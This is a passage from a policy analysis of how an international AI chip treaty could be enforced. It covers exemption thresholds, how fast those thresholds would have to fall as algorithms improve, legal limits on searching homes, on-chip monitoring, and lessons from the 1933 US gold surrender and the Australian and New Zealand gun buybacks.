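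Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, could report where the chip is. Owners could refuse the necessary update, so Scher and colleagues suggest combining it with important security patches. Since gamers often install new drivers to play new games, this method might reach more homes than any other, but it would also make every updated computer report on its owner.

Reporting and payment depend on owners coming forward, and the best evidence on whether they would is how people responded when governments called in gold and firearms. Officials would need inspections for owners who didn't come forward. If the line were eight chips, they would mostly inspect offices and laboratories, but if it were one, they would have to enter homes.

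The column under one H100 is empty partly because of a technical judgement and partly because Scher and colleagues chose not to propose searches for single chips. A one-chip line would be slightly easier to enforce than the empty column suggests, because officials would be looking for owners of two or more H100s, although two H100s fit in one desktop computer.

### Why the line may have to fall

If the computation needed for a given AI capability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a line that started at 16 H100s would have to drop below one H100 in its third year to hold the risk constant. After about three years and four months, a home gaming PC with a single RTX 5090 would be over the line, and the treaty would apply to it.

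The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Its data end in 2023 and cover pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the figure alongside two similar estimates, including a 2025 guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025, including their later training. For each level of ability, it fits a trend through the models that reached that level with less computation than any before them. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year in the median trend and about 60-fold in a weighted average. MIRI expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold. That year is almost over, and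 negotiations have not begun. If the central guess was right, a line set at 16 chips in December 2025 should already be at about 0.8.

There are good reasons to doubt the highest figures. One participant in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought a 16- to 26-fold fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score was reasonable or slightly high, but that it overstated algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that developers can train models to do well on particular tests, and some of the fitted lines are based on a handful of models. A tenfold annual gain would also imply a millionfold improvement in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are not very different. The article's best guess is still tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold.

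The gains may also be smaller for people with little hardware. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the past decade's gains in pretraining came from inventions that help more as training runs get larger. Most of the other inventions it tested had small effects, which together amounted to less than a tenfold gain. From these results, Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2.23-fold a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP, although this extrapolates from far smaller experiments. If this is right, a cap on training would itself prevent much of the progress, and the line could fall more slowly.

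| Annual fall in computation needed | Line after one year | After two years | After three years | One RTX 5090 exceeds the line after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold (from MIT FutureTech's results) | 7.2 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 4.5 years |
| 3-fold (used by Scher and colleagues) | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.3 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 19 months |
| 20-fold (MIRI's expectation) | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 15 months |
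| 60-fold (MIRI's weighted average) | 0.3 | 0.004 | Under 0.0001 | 11 months |

The number of owners jumps in the last column. Valve, which runs the online games shop Steam, reported 132 million monthly users in 2021. If one in a hundred owned a card that fast, more than a million homes would hold a covered cluster.

Better training data could make even the slow estimates too optimistic for a treaty. Epoch AI considers better data a major cause of recent progress, including data from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and took 3 per cent of the computation. Someone with eight chips could distil any strong published model in the same way.

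The most recent evidence is harder to convert into a line based on the number of chips. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's internal figures on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses those figures for the evaluation organisation METR. The data cover 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

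The 16-chip line doesn't necessarily have to fall seven times as fast, because perplexity can improve through more computation as well as better methods, and only better methods help someone with a fixed number of chips. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that both contributed. On its account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the jump was a one-time catch-up. But it also means that a company can hold back research for two years and then release its effects within months, which makes it hard for officials to adjust a line by watching the trend.

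Under any of these estimates, lowering the line from 16 chips to eight gains little time, less than eight months at threefold a year and less than three months at 20-fold.

### Restricting research to keep officials out of homes

Scher and colleagues would rather stop algorithmic progress than keep lowering the chip limit until it covers home computers. Their research rules would cover methods that greatly reduce the computation needed for general-purpose AI, and methods for training across scattered machines outside monitored facilities. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Governments could monitor those people through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers, without having to monitor millions of computer owners.

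They are uneasy about this and say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But they expect that consumer computers would otherwise become dangerous in time, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies likewise pairs its limit of eight chips with a research ban, on the grounds that building AI will not always take enormous computing power.

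The choice also intrudes on privacy, since it puts a profession under observation for what its members think and write about. But it affects far fewer people, and they would know that the rules applied to them. The ban would have to slow progress substantially. If it cut progress from threefold a year to threefold a decade, a line of 16 chips would not need to fall to one for about 25 years. If it cut progress only to threefold every two years, the line would need to fall to one in about five.

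Officials would have some warning of steady progress but might have none of a sudden invention. The transformer cut the computation needed roughly sevenfold, which would have lowered a safe line from 16 chips to about two. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the legal limit the same day, but finding the newly covered owners would take years. Scher and colleagues also concede that the agreement would not withstand a successful approach to AI that needed far less computation than present methods.

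The small number of specialists offers less protection once AI can do the research. Scher and colleagues warn that a system able to automate much of AI development could find more efficient algorithms and so make up for limits on hardware. If developers publish such a model before a treaty begins, someone could run it on exempt chips, and interviews with human researchers would not reveal the work. As with other open models, controlling the release of these systems before the treaty would do more good than searching homes.

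### Heat cameras, smart meters and the right to respect for the home

If negotiators chose a one-chip line, American police enforcing it would still be bound by the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and which judges apply most strongly to the home. A treaty could not change that, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement does not free the government from the Bill of Rights.

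The closest case is *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), which concerned the heat coming from a house. In 1992, federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis under lamps in Florence, Oregon. They pointed a thermal camera at the house from a car on the street and saw that part of it was unusually warm. They used the result to get a warrant and found more than 100 plants. The Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that the scan was a search. Police normally need a warrant before they use a device that is not in general public use to learn details of a home that they could otherwise learn only by going in.

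Three RTX 5090s at full load give off about 1.7 kilowatts, roughly as much as a portable heater, and a thermal camera might well detect that heat through a thin wall. Under *Kyllo*, however, officers could not drive down a street scanning each house for hidden chips. They would first need evidence about a particular address, such as a delivery record or a credible informant, and by then the camera would add little. The ruling may have weakened, since people can now buy thermal cameras that plug into a phone, and a government could argue that such cameras are in general public use. Businesses have less protection from observation. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Court allowed officials to photograph an industrial site from the air without a warrant, so a line at eight would raise fewer of these difficulties than a line at one.

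Smart meters look more promising, because the utility has already collected the data. Naperville, Illinois, which runs its own electricity supply, installed meters that recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes, and residents sued. In 2018, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held that collecting the data was a search, because consumption patterns can reveal what people do at home. But the court found the search reasonable, because the city wanted the data to run a modern grid, had no plan to use the data to prosecute anyone, and intruded only slightly. The judges warned that they might decide otherwise if the city took readings more often or if police could get the data more easily.

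A search for chips would remove the main reason Naperville won, because the readings would go to officials looking for violations, a purpose unrelated to supplying electricity. But the decision binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and many Americans buy power from private companies, whose records police have often obtained without a warrant. Officials elsewhere might therefore get the data lawfully and still have too little evidence to justify entering a home. Readings taken every 15 minutes would show that a machine ran steadily day and night, but not whether it was a computer, a heated aquarium or a dehumidifier.

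American law allows some inspections without suspicion of a particular person. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court required warrants for housing inspections but let judges grant them for a whole area, based on factors such as the age of the buildings. A government could ask for area warrants to look for chips, but it would have trouble showing that one street was more likely than another to contain them. Another obstacle is that the Court approved area warrants partly because housing inspectors were not looking for evidence of crime. Scher and colleagues cite the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for applying a treaty to private firms. That law requires the government to get a warrant when an owner refuses an inspection, and it would be a sensible model here.

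Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. A government may interfere only if the law provides for it and it is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as national security or public safety. The European Court of Human Rights has extended the word "home" to some workplaces, starting with a lawyer's office in *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992). A university or small company could therefore invoke Article 8, though states have more freedom to inspect business premises than homes.

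Two other rulings suggest how the court might treat a search for chips. In *Funke v. France* (1993), it found that customs officers had violated Article 8 by searching a house without a judge's approval, under powers that were too broad. In *Buck v. Germany* (2005), it found that police had acted disproportionately by searching a man's home and business to find out who had been driving a speeding car. Proportionality would decide most chip cases. A judge would probably approve a search for a cluster that could help cause mass deaths, if the government could show the danger, but a power to enter any home that might contain three graphics cards would be very hard to defend.

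These protections would also affect trust between governments. People in China have much weaker protection against police searches, so the Chinese government could enforce a one-chip line at home more thoroughly than the American government could. Chinese officials might then reasonably doubt American declarations, even if the American government did everything its courts allowed.

### Backdoors, underground use and authoritarian abuse

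Chips that monitor themselves could spare people a visit from inspectors. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers using such a mechanism within a country to check that nobody is misusing a model, including models that anyone can download. But Ball argues that it would be at least a government-mandated security hole in every advanced AI chip, and at worst a backdoor through which the government could watch all AI computing. Chinese hackers have already exploited legally required access of this kind, breaking into American telephone networks partly through the systems used for police wiretaps.

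This objection is much stronger if the line is set at one chip rather than 16. With a line at 16, the monitoring hardware would sit mainly in declared facilities with guards and other protections, whereas a line at one would put it in computers that people use for letters, photographs and bank accounts. The draft would also allow mechanisms that let the treaty's Executive Council switch chips off remotely. That is a serious but manageable concession for a large data centre, but in a home computer it would let American and Chinese officials jointly switch off a private person's machine.

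The technology would also arrive late. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop reliable on-chip meters, then four more years to deploy them widely. If the line fell threefold each year, it would be below 0.04 of an H100, or about a tenth of an RTX 5090, after five and a half years, the earliest the meters could be widespread. Ansari recommends hardware that reveals tampering, since tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. That works at nuclear sites because inspectors return to check the seals, so using it for chips in homes would still require inspectors to visit each home.

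Ball also expects such controls to push AI into an underground market, because people can already run capable models on their own machines and train modest ones across scattered computers. This seems likely with a one-chip limit and less so with an eight-chip limit, since most owners of that many chips are institutions with auditors and reputations to protect. An underground market would directly damage a treaty. People who might have reported a suspicious project would hesitate if doing so exposed their own illegally kept graphics card, and police would have to pick out a few dangerous buyers among many harmless ones.

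Ball cites US export policy as an example of how controls expand. Within about two years, it grew from covering a small set of products to the plan for worldwide licensing, while the agency in charge lacked money and modern computer systems. A chip treaty could expand in the same way, since each evasion below the line would be an argument for lowering it, and an overstretched agency may search carelessly.

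The broader fear is that governments would use the treaty to control their own citizens. Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse centralised computing, monitored training and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people might control the most powerful technology, with little to stop them from making their power permanent. A halt would leave time to create institutions that could prevent this. Scher and colleagues add that governments already conduct surveillance and inspect nuclear sites, and that a treaty could limit abuse through shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

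This is a reasonable defence of having a treaty, for anyone who thinks superintelligence is close, but it doesn't justify every possible line. It compares a halt with a race, whereas a negotiator choosing between 16 chips and one has already decided on a halt and must ask what the extra powers would add. Lowering the line to one would remove the safeguard of narrow powers and the protection that Sastry and colleagues see in leaving small-scale computing alone. Existing surveillance is also poor reassurance, because a government that already watches its citizens could use a new right to search for computers for other purposes. In an authoritarian country, officials could cite a suspected graphics card as a reason to enter a critic's home.

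### If a small cluster could cause a catastrophe

All these objections are much weaker if eight chips, or one, can produce something that kills millions of people. A line at 16 would then protect owners' privacy while allowing them to build it. Governments already refuse to exempt small amounts of some things, which is why nobody may keep even a small sample of smallpox at home. Privacy at home already has limits too, since the courts that protect houses from thermal cameras also issue warrants to search them.

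Even imperfect enforcement would help in that situation. A ban on larger sets would stop shops from selling them openly, deter people with jobs and families to lose, and let police charge suspects before they finished training a model. If only a few hundred people in the world would ever try, making most of them give up might delay a catastrophe by years. Someone who puts a high probability on catastrophe should accept a good deal of intrusion for that delay.

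Evidence of such a danger would also count against the remedy. Once one H100 was enough, further progress would soon make gaming cards enough, and then laptops. Officials would have to keep lowering the line to cover more hardware each month, with no search method that Scher and colleagues rate as useful. The people most willing to defy the law would be the least likely to report their chips.

A line at eight chips would be easier to enforce than a line at one, because most owners of clusters that size are institutions that officials can find and courts will let them inspect. If negotiators required owners of clusters just under the surrender limit to report them, that duty could start at eight chips. For anything smaller, negotiators would do better to focus on the research ban, limits on the speed and memory of new cards, and keeping dangerous models unpublished. If those measures failed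 and one chip became enough to be dangerous, police would still need warrants for particular suspects, and governments would need defences against whatever was built by people the police missed.

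## When governments called in gold and firearms

Wherever negotiators set the exemption threshold, officials would depend on most owners to report their chips voluntarily, because few search methods work on small clusters. No government has tried this with chips, so the nearest evidence comes only by analogy, from orders to hand over other lawful property such as gold and firearms.

*AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project* (2018) asked whether people should need a licence to own a computer, as they do for a firearm. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by a co-author of the MIRI draft, argues that historical analogies can answer people who think AI can't be regulated at all, since governments have done similar things before. It adds that the analogies don't show a treaty would be routine or easy.

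### The American gold order of 1933

Early in 1933, Americans were withdrawing gold from failing banks. On 5 April, *Executive Order 6102* (Roosevelt, 1933) required them to deliver their gold coin, bullion and gold certificates (paper money backed by gold) to a bank in the Federal Reserve System by 1 May. The bank would pay them the same amount in other money. The Treasury could extend the deadline in cases of extraordinary hardship and pay reasonable transport costs. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to ten years in prison, or both.

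The order exempted gold by amount, type and use. Each person could keep $100 in gold coin and certificates, a little under five ounces of gold at the official price of $20.67. Collectors could keep rare coins, and jewellers, dentists and manufacturers could keep what they customarily needed for their work. The exemption for art was still in dispute in 1962, when a Nevada jury decided that a casino could keep a solid gold rooster.

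At the end of February 1933, the public and commercial banks held about $571 million in gold coin and $649 million in gold certificates. By the end of January 1934, they held $287 million and $178 million, having given up half of the coin and 73 per cent of the certificates. They may have kept more of the coin because it was still gold even if hidden, while the Treasury would no longer redeem the certificates. Commercial banks could hardly hide their coin, so households probably returned less than half of theirs.

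More than 70 per cent of the fall in gold coin came in March, before Roosevelt signed the order. The government had closed every bank early that month, and the Federal Reserve had asked for the names of customers who had recently withdrawn gold and not returned it. That list may well have brought in more gold than the surrender order did, although the reopening of sound banks also gave people less reason to keep gold at home.

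The $100 exemption made it impossible to judge how many people were disobeying. About $311 million in gold coin was still outstanding at the end of 1933, and 3.1 million people could have lawfully held all of it at $100 each. The Treasury Secretary abolished the exemption on 28 December, and the final deadline for surrender was 17 January. Coin holdings fell by only another $24 million in January. People had little reason to comply, since the Treasury was still paying $20.67 an ounce when the market price was about $33.

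Officials then dropped the remaining $287 million from their statistics, assuming people had mostly lost it, exported it or put it in collections. But losses and unrecorded exports probably account for less than $100 million of it, so most was still in private hands, much of it illegally. The draft treaty guards against this kind of write-off by counting a broken chip as working until officials certify its destruction.

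Two weeks after the deadline, the government raised the official price to $35, 69 per cent more than it had paid the people who obeyed. Critics called the gold policy "completely immoral", according to Federal Reserve History's *Roosevelt's Gold Program*, though economic historians generally believe it helped the country recover from the Depression. Even if such a policy works, owners may learn from it to wait for a better offer next time. A government buying chips could avoid this by promising early sellers the benefit of any later increase in price.

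### Prosecutions for keeping gold

Roosevelt replaced the April order on 28 August. Owners now had to file a sworn return giving their name and address and the type, amount and location of their gold. The same $100 exemption applied, and this time it included bullion. The government was therefore building its register almost four months after the deadline for surrender.

The first person charged was Frederick Barber Campbell, a New York lawyer who had deposited 27 numbered gold bars at Chase National Bank. He asked for them back on 16 September, and the bank refused. A grand jury indicted him eleven days later for failing to register gold worth about $200,000, as Time's *Gold Indictment No. 1* reported. A second charge, for keeping the gold, soon followed.

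In *Campbell v. Chase Nat. Bank of City of New York* (Woolsey, 1933), the judge dismissed the charge of keeping the gold because the president had issued the requisition order himself, although Congress had given that power to the Treasury Secretary. The judge let the charge of failing to report the gold go ahead. The Treasury Secretary corrected the mistake with his own order of 28 December. Prosecutors continued to rely on the duty to report, and charged several more people with breaking it in *United States v. Driscoll* (Brewster, 1935).

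The case gives some support for requiring reports from owners just below a surrender limit, since the duty to report survived a legal error that defeated the duty to surrender. Campbell, the first defendant, had kept numbered bars in a bank vault, so prosecutors could prove what he owned from the bank's records. They had no such evidence against someone with coins in a drawer. A laboratory that bought its H100s from a server maker is in much the same position as Campbell, while a gamer who bought a used card for cash is closer to the person with the coins.

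In 1954, the government relaxed the rules for coin collectors by treating every gold coin minted before April 1933 as a collector's item. The general ban on private gold had begun as an emergency measure that gave people less than a month to comply. It remained in some form for more than 41 years, until the end of 1974.

### Australia's gun buyback

On 28 April 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, the national and state governments agreed to ban self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns, and to buy them back. Most states collected the guns between October 1996 and September 1997.

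The agreement distinguished guns mainly by how they worked. Owners could keep bolt-action rifles and double-barrelled shotguns under the new licensing rules. Farmers and professional pest controllers could apply to keep certain less powerful self-loading guns for their work, but only official users such as the police and the army could have the more powerful ones. People could therefore still do most hunting and target shooting with lawful guns.

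Governments paid owners according to a national price list based on prices in March 1996, before the massacre. They collected about 640,000 guns and paid about A$304 million in compensation, an average of A$475 a gun, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997). The money came from a temporary increase in the income levy that helps fund public healthcare. In a survey by a shooters' association, about two-thirds of the members who gave an opinion were satisfied with their compensation.

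Nobody knew how many banned guns there were, because some states had no register and the others kept different records. Officials combined the states' rough guesses into an estimate of 1.5 million, which would mean owners handed in 43 per cent. Later estimates of the proportion range from 40 to 80 per cent.

Surveys gave different estimates of how many people owned a banned gun. In mid-1996, researchers estimated that at least 467,000 people did. A year later, they estimated that about 650,000 had owned one at the start. The Attorney-General's Department distrusted the first figure because many people did not yet know which guns the law covered. Owners of AI hardware would have the same difficulty, since few people could say offhand whether the shared memory in their desktop computer counted towards a treaty's limit.

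The later survey found that about 27 per cent of these owners still had a banned gun three-quarters of the way through the scheme, though most of them said they would probably surrender it. The department never set a target for how many guns to collect, because it considered its information too poor. The Australian National Audit Office replied that a properly designed survey could have produced a more reliable estimate, and that without a target it was hard to tell how well the scheme had worked.

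The payments also attracted weapons nobody had planned for. Owners brought in machine guns and grenade launchers that had been illegal for years, and a dealer in Tasmania received about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts. The Northern Territory paid about A$20,000 each for aircraft cannon from the Second World War, while Queensland paid about A$2,500 for the same type. A government that bought chips would likewise receive a lot of hardware that was useless for training models, and if countries paid different prices, sellers would look for the highest.

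Reuter and Mouzos (2003) noted that no mass murder in Australia since the buyback had involved firearms, but that such crimes were too rare for this to show much. The same problem would be far worse for a chip treaty. If no superintelligence appeared for ten years, the surrender rule might have prevented it, or the research ban might have, or nobody might have been close to building one.

### New Zealand's gun buyback

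After a gunman killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques on 15 March 2019, New Zealand banned most semi-automatic firearms within a month. The law also covered large magazines and certain parts. It exempted small-calibre rifles and some shotguns if their magazines were small, and it let pest controllers, collectors, museums and a few others apply to keep banned guns. By February 2020, the police had received 1,750 applications, of which they had approved 611, refused 117 and not yet decided the rest.

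The buyback ran from June to December 2019. Owners received 95 per cent of a gun's base price if it was nearly new, 70 per cent if it was used and 25 per cent if it was in poor condition. The base price was the market value just before the attack. People without a firearms licence got no money, but the police would not prosecute them for handing a gun in. Owners could keep some guns if an approved gunsmith permanently altered them to comply with the law, and the police paid up to NZ$300 towards the work.

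By 13 February 2020, owners had handed in or altered 61,332 banned guns. Police estimates of the original number ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000, so the total was higher than the lowest estimate but only 26 per cent of the highest. In *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020), the Office of the Auditor-General praised how the police had run the collections but could not determine the level of compliance or whether the scheme had been worth the money.

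New Zealand once kept a register of individual guns. A check in 1973 found mistakes in two-thirds of the entries, and officials decided that keeping it on paper cost more than it was worth. From 1983, the country licensed gun owners but no longer recorded most of their guns. The police did keep records of military-style semi-automatics, which required a special endorsement on the owner's licence. By February 2020, owners had handed in 10,009 of the 15,037 on record, and the police were processing another 4,211. Officers had names and addresses to help them follow up the remaining 817, about 5 per cent.

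Even this result is slightly uncertain, because earlier counts of the same records gave totals as low as 13,175. It also covers the owners most likely to cooperate, since they had already applied for special permission and submitted to extra checks. The register therefore doesn't fully explain the high rate, but it clearly let the police measure the rate and see whom to call.

The table compares the three schemes' results by type of property, with separate rows for the guns that New Zealand had recorded and for all banned guns.

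| Property | Amount before collection | Handed in or otherwise accounted for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US gold coin, 1933 to 1934 | $571 million | $284 million | 50% |
| US gold certificates, 1933 to 1934 | $649 million | $471 million | 73% |
| Banned guns in Australia | About 1.5 million, a rough estimate | About 640,000 | 43%, or 40–80% in later estimates |
| All banned guns in New Zealand | 55,000 to 240,000 | 61,332 | Between 26% and all |
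| Recorded military-style guns in New Zealand | 15,037 | 14,220 | 95% |

Better use of existing records might not have fixed the estimate for New Zealand's other guns. Brett Hudson, the opposition's police spokesperson, complained in a statement carried by Scoop that customs and the police both recorded imported guns but never reconciled their figures. Economists who reviewed the estimates for the police thought more work on existing data would help only a little. Import categories did not match the legal definition of a banned gun, and owners could turn a permitted gun into a banned one by changing a part. A treaty annex could create the same problem if it separated gaming cards from AI chips by their memory, because workshops can add memory to a card after customs has recorded it.

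### A register of chips

Officials would have an easier task with data-centre chips than the Australian police had with guns, because a few companies make and buy most of the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a basic register of the most advanced chips could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each chip could later have its own digital identity. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, based on makers' records and existing government registers. They would set the threshold for registering data-centre chips fairly low, because a register costs little and would make it much easier to impose further controls if small amounts of computing turned out to be dangerous.

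That reasoning is sound for officials, but it worries owners. The gold exemption lasted less than nine months. Britain banned certain self-loading and pump-action guns in 1988 and then, as Reuter and Mouzos recount, most handguns in 1997. Each time, the government took guns it had previously let people keep. This history strengthens the case for guaranteeing registered owners notice and compensation.

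The timing of registration also matters, because owners who have to register after a ban already know that answering honestly means giving up any banned guns. *The main reforms*, a chapter on Australia's new laws, reports that the country introduced registration of all firearms together with its ban. Browne and Tidswell (1997) reported in *Upset by Lone Gunman's Killing Spree, Australians Turn in Weapons* that the first national picture of private gun ownership came from the buyback itself, when officials counted 2.5 million guns held by 1.2 million licensed owners. That count came too late to help with the collection.

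*The Closing Window* (2026) therefore urges governments to identify stocks of AI chips now, before they decide whether to restrain AI. It also recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them remote access to large data centres instead, because chips spread among many small owners would be much harder to collect later. Limiting sales would make a future surrender order easier to enforce, but it would place some of a treaty's burdens on universities and small companies before any government had agreed to one. Recording the sales would achieve much of the same benefit with less burden.

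A register listing private addresses with graphics cards worth thousands of dollars each would also be a target for thieves, and it could leak. In December 2019, an unauthorised change to the software for New Zealand's buyback exposed gun owners' details to a firearms dealer, who opened 436 people's records. Thirty-four of those records included details such as bank account and licence numbers. These risks are a good reason to register data-centre chips, which mostly belong to institutions, and leave single gaming cards out.

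Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that rules on chips needn't affect ordinary devices. An H100 costs about $40,000, so cheap laptops don't contain one, and combining hundreds of small chips is very inefficient. The 1933 gold order similarly left most families unaffected, because they did not have $100 in gold to spare. But price is a less reliable guide to hardware than it was to gold. An ounce of gold was the same in any household, while a dollar buys considerably more computing capacity in a gaming card than in an H100.

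### Where the analogy fails

Gold does not degrade, and a well-kept rifle can work for many decades, but a chip normally loses most of its resale value within several years as faster ones replace it. That should make owners more willing to give up chips than gold or firearms, and it limits how long a hidden stock of chips remains useful.

A treaty could weaken both effects. If it restricted the design and production of new chips, old ones would become scarcer and nothing better would replace them. People who hid gold in 1933 gained from this kind of government action. And if algorithms kept improving, the same hidden chips could train a more capable model each year, even as some broke down. So hidden chips would lose value over time only if the ban on better training methods worked.

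Hidden gold and firearms give off no signal, but chips need electricity and cooling whenever they do anything a treaty forbids. This helps inspectors find large clusters but is of little use with small ones. Someone who hides chips and never switches them on has not yet done any harm, and a lasting amnesty could still bring those chips in. Australia and New Zealand both ended their gun buybacks on a fixed date. That made sense as a way to press people to act, but a deadline for chips would be a mistake if it left a repentant owner with no safe way to come forward.

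Remote access should make chip surrender much easier to accept. An Australian who gave up a self-loading rifle could no longer use it, but a laboratory could keep running most of its programs on its own chips in another building. New Zealand offered something similar by letting owners keep their guns once a gunsmith had made them less dangerous. Gunsmiths had altered 2,717 guns by the end of the scheme, a small share of the total, partly because the option became available only halfway through.

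Both buybacks also followed massacres that were national news. New Zealand's parliament passed its ban almost unanimously. Gun Control Australia, an advocacy group, puts public support for Australia's agreement at around 88 per cent in late 1996. Gun owners who disliked the new laws could at least see what the banned weapons had done. Superintelligence has not killed anyone, and MIRI argues that the first disaster it causes might kill everyone. A government would therefore have to persuade chip owners with test results, forecasts and accidents involving weaker systems. It would probably get less cooperation than Australia did unless something frightening had happened first.

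The most serious difference is that uncollected chips can be combined to do more harm than they could separately. If Australia's original estimate was right, about 860,000 banned guns stayed in private hands. Each remained dangerous, but every gun the police collected still removed some risk, and the rest could not be combined into a different kind of weapon. Scher and colleagues want chips in monitored facilities partly to prevent breakout, in which a country races to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it.

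Suppose a country had 10,000 H100s in small covered clusters and matched New Zealand's best result by accounting for 95 per cent of them. The other 500 might be in 50 university cupboards, with ten in each, too few to break the limit on possession. Or one group might have collected all 500 in a single building, where, on the draft's assumptions, it could finish a banned training run in 23 days. A compliance report that gave only the percentage would not distinguish between these cases. Officials would need to know who had bought the missing chips and whether many had gone to the same buyer. They could learn this only from sales records kept before the order.
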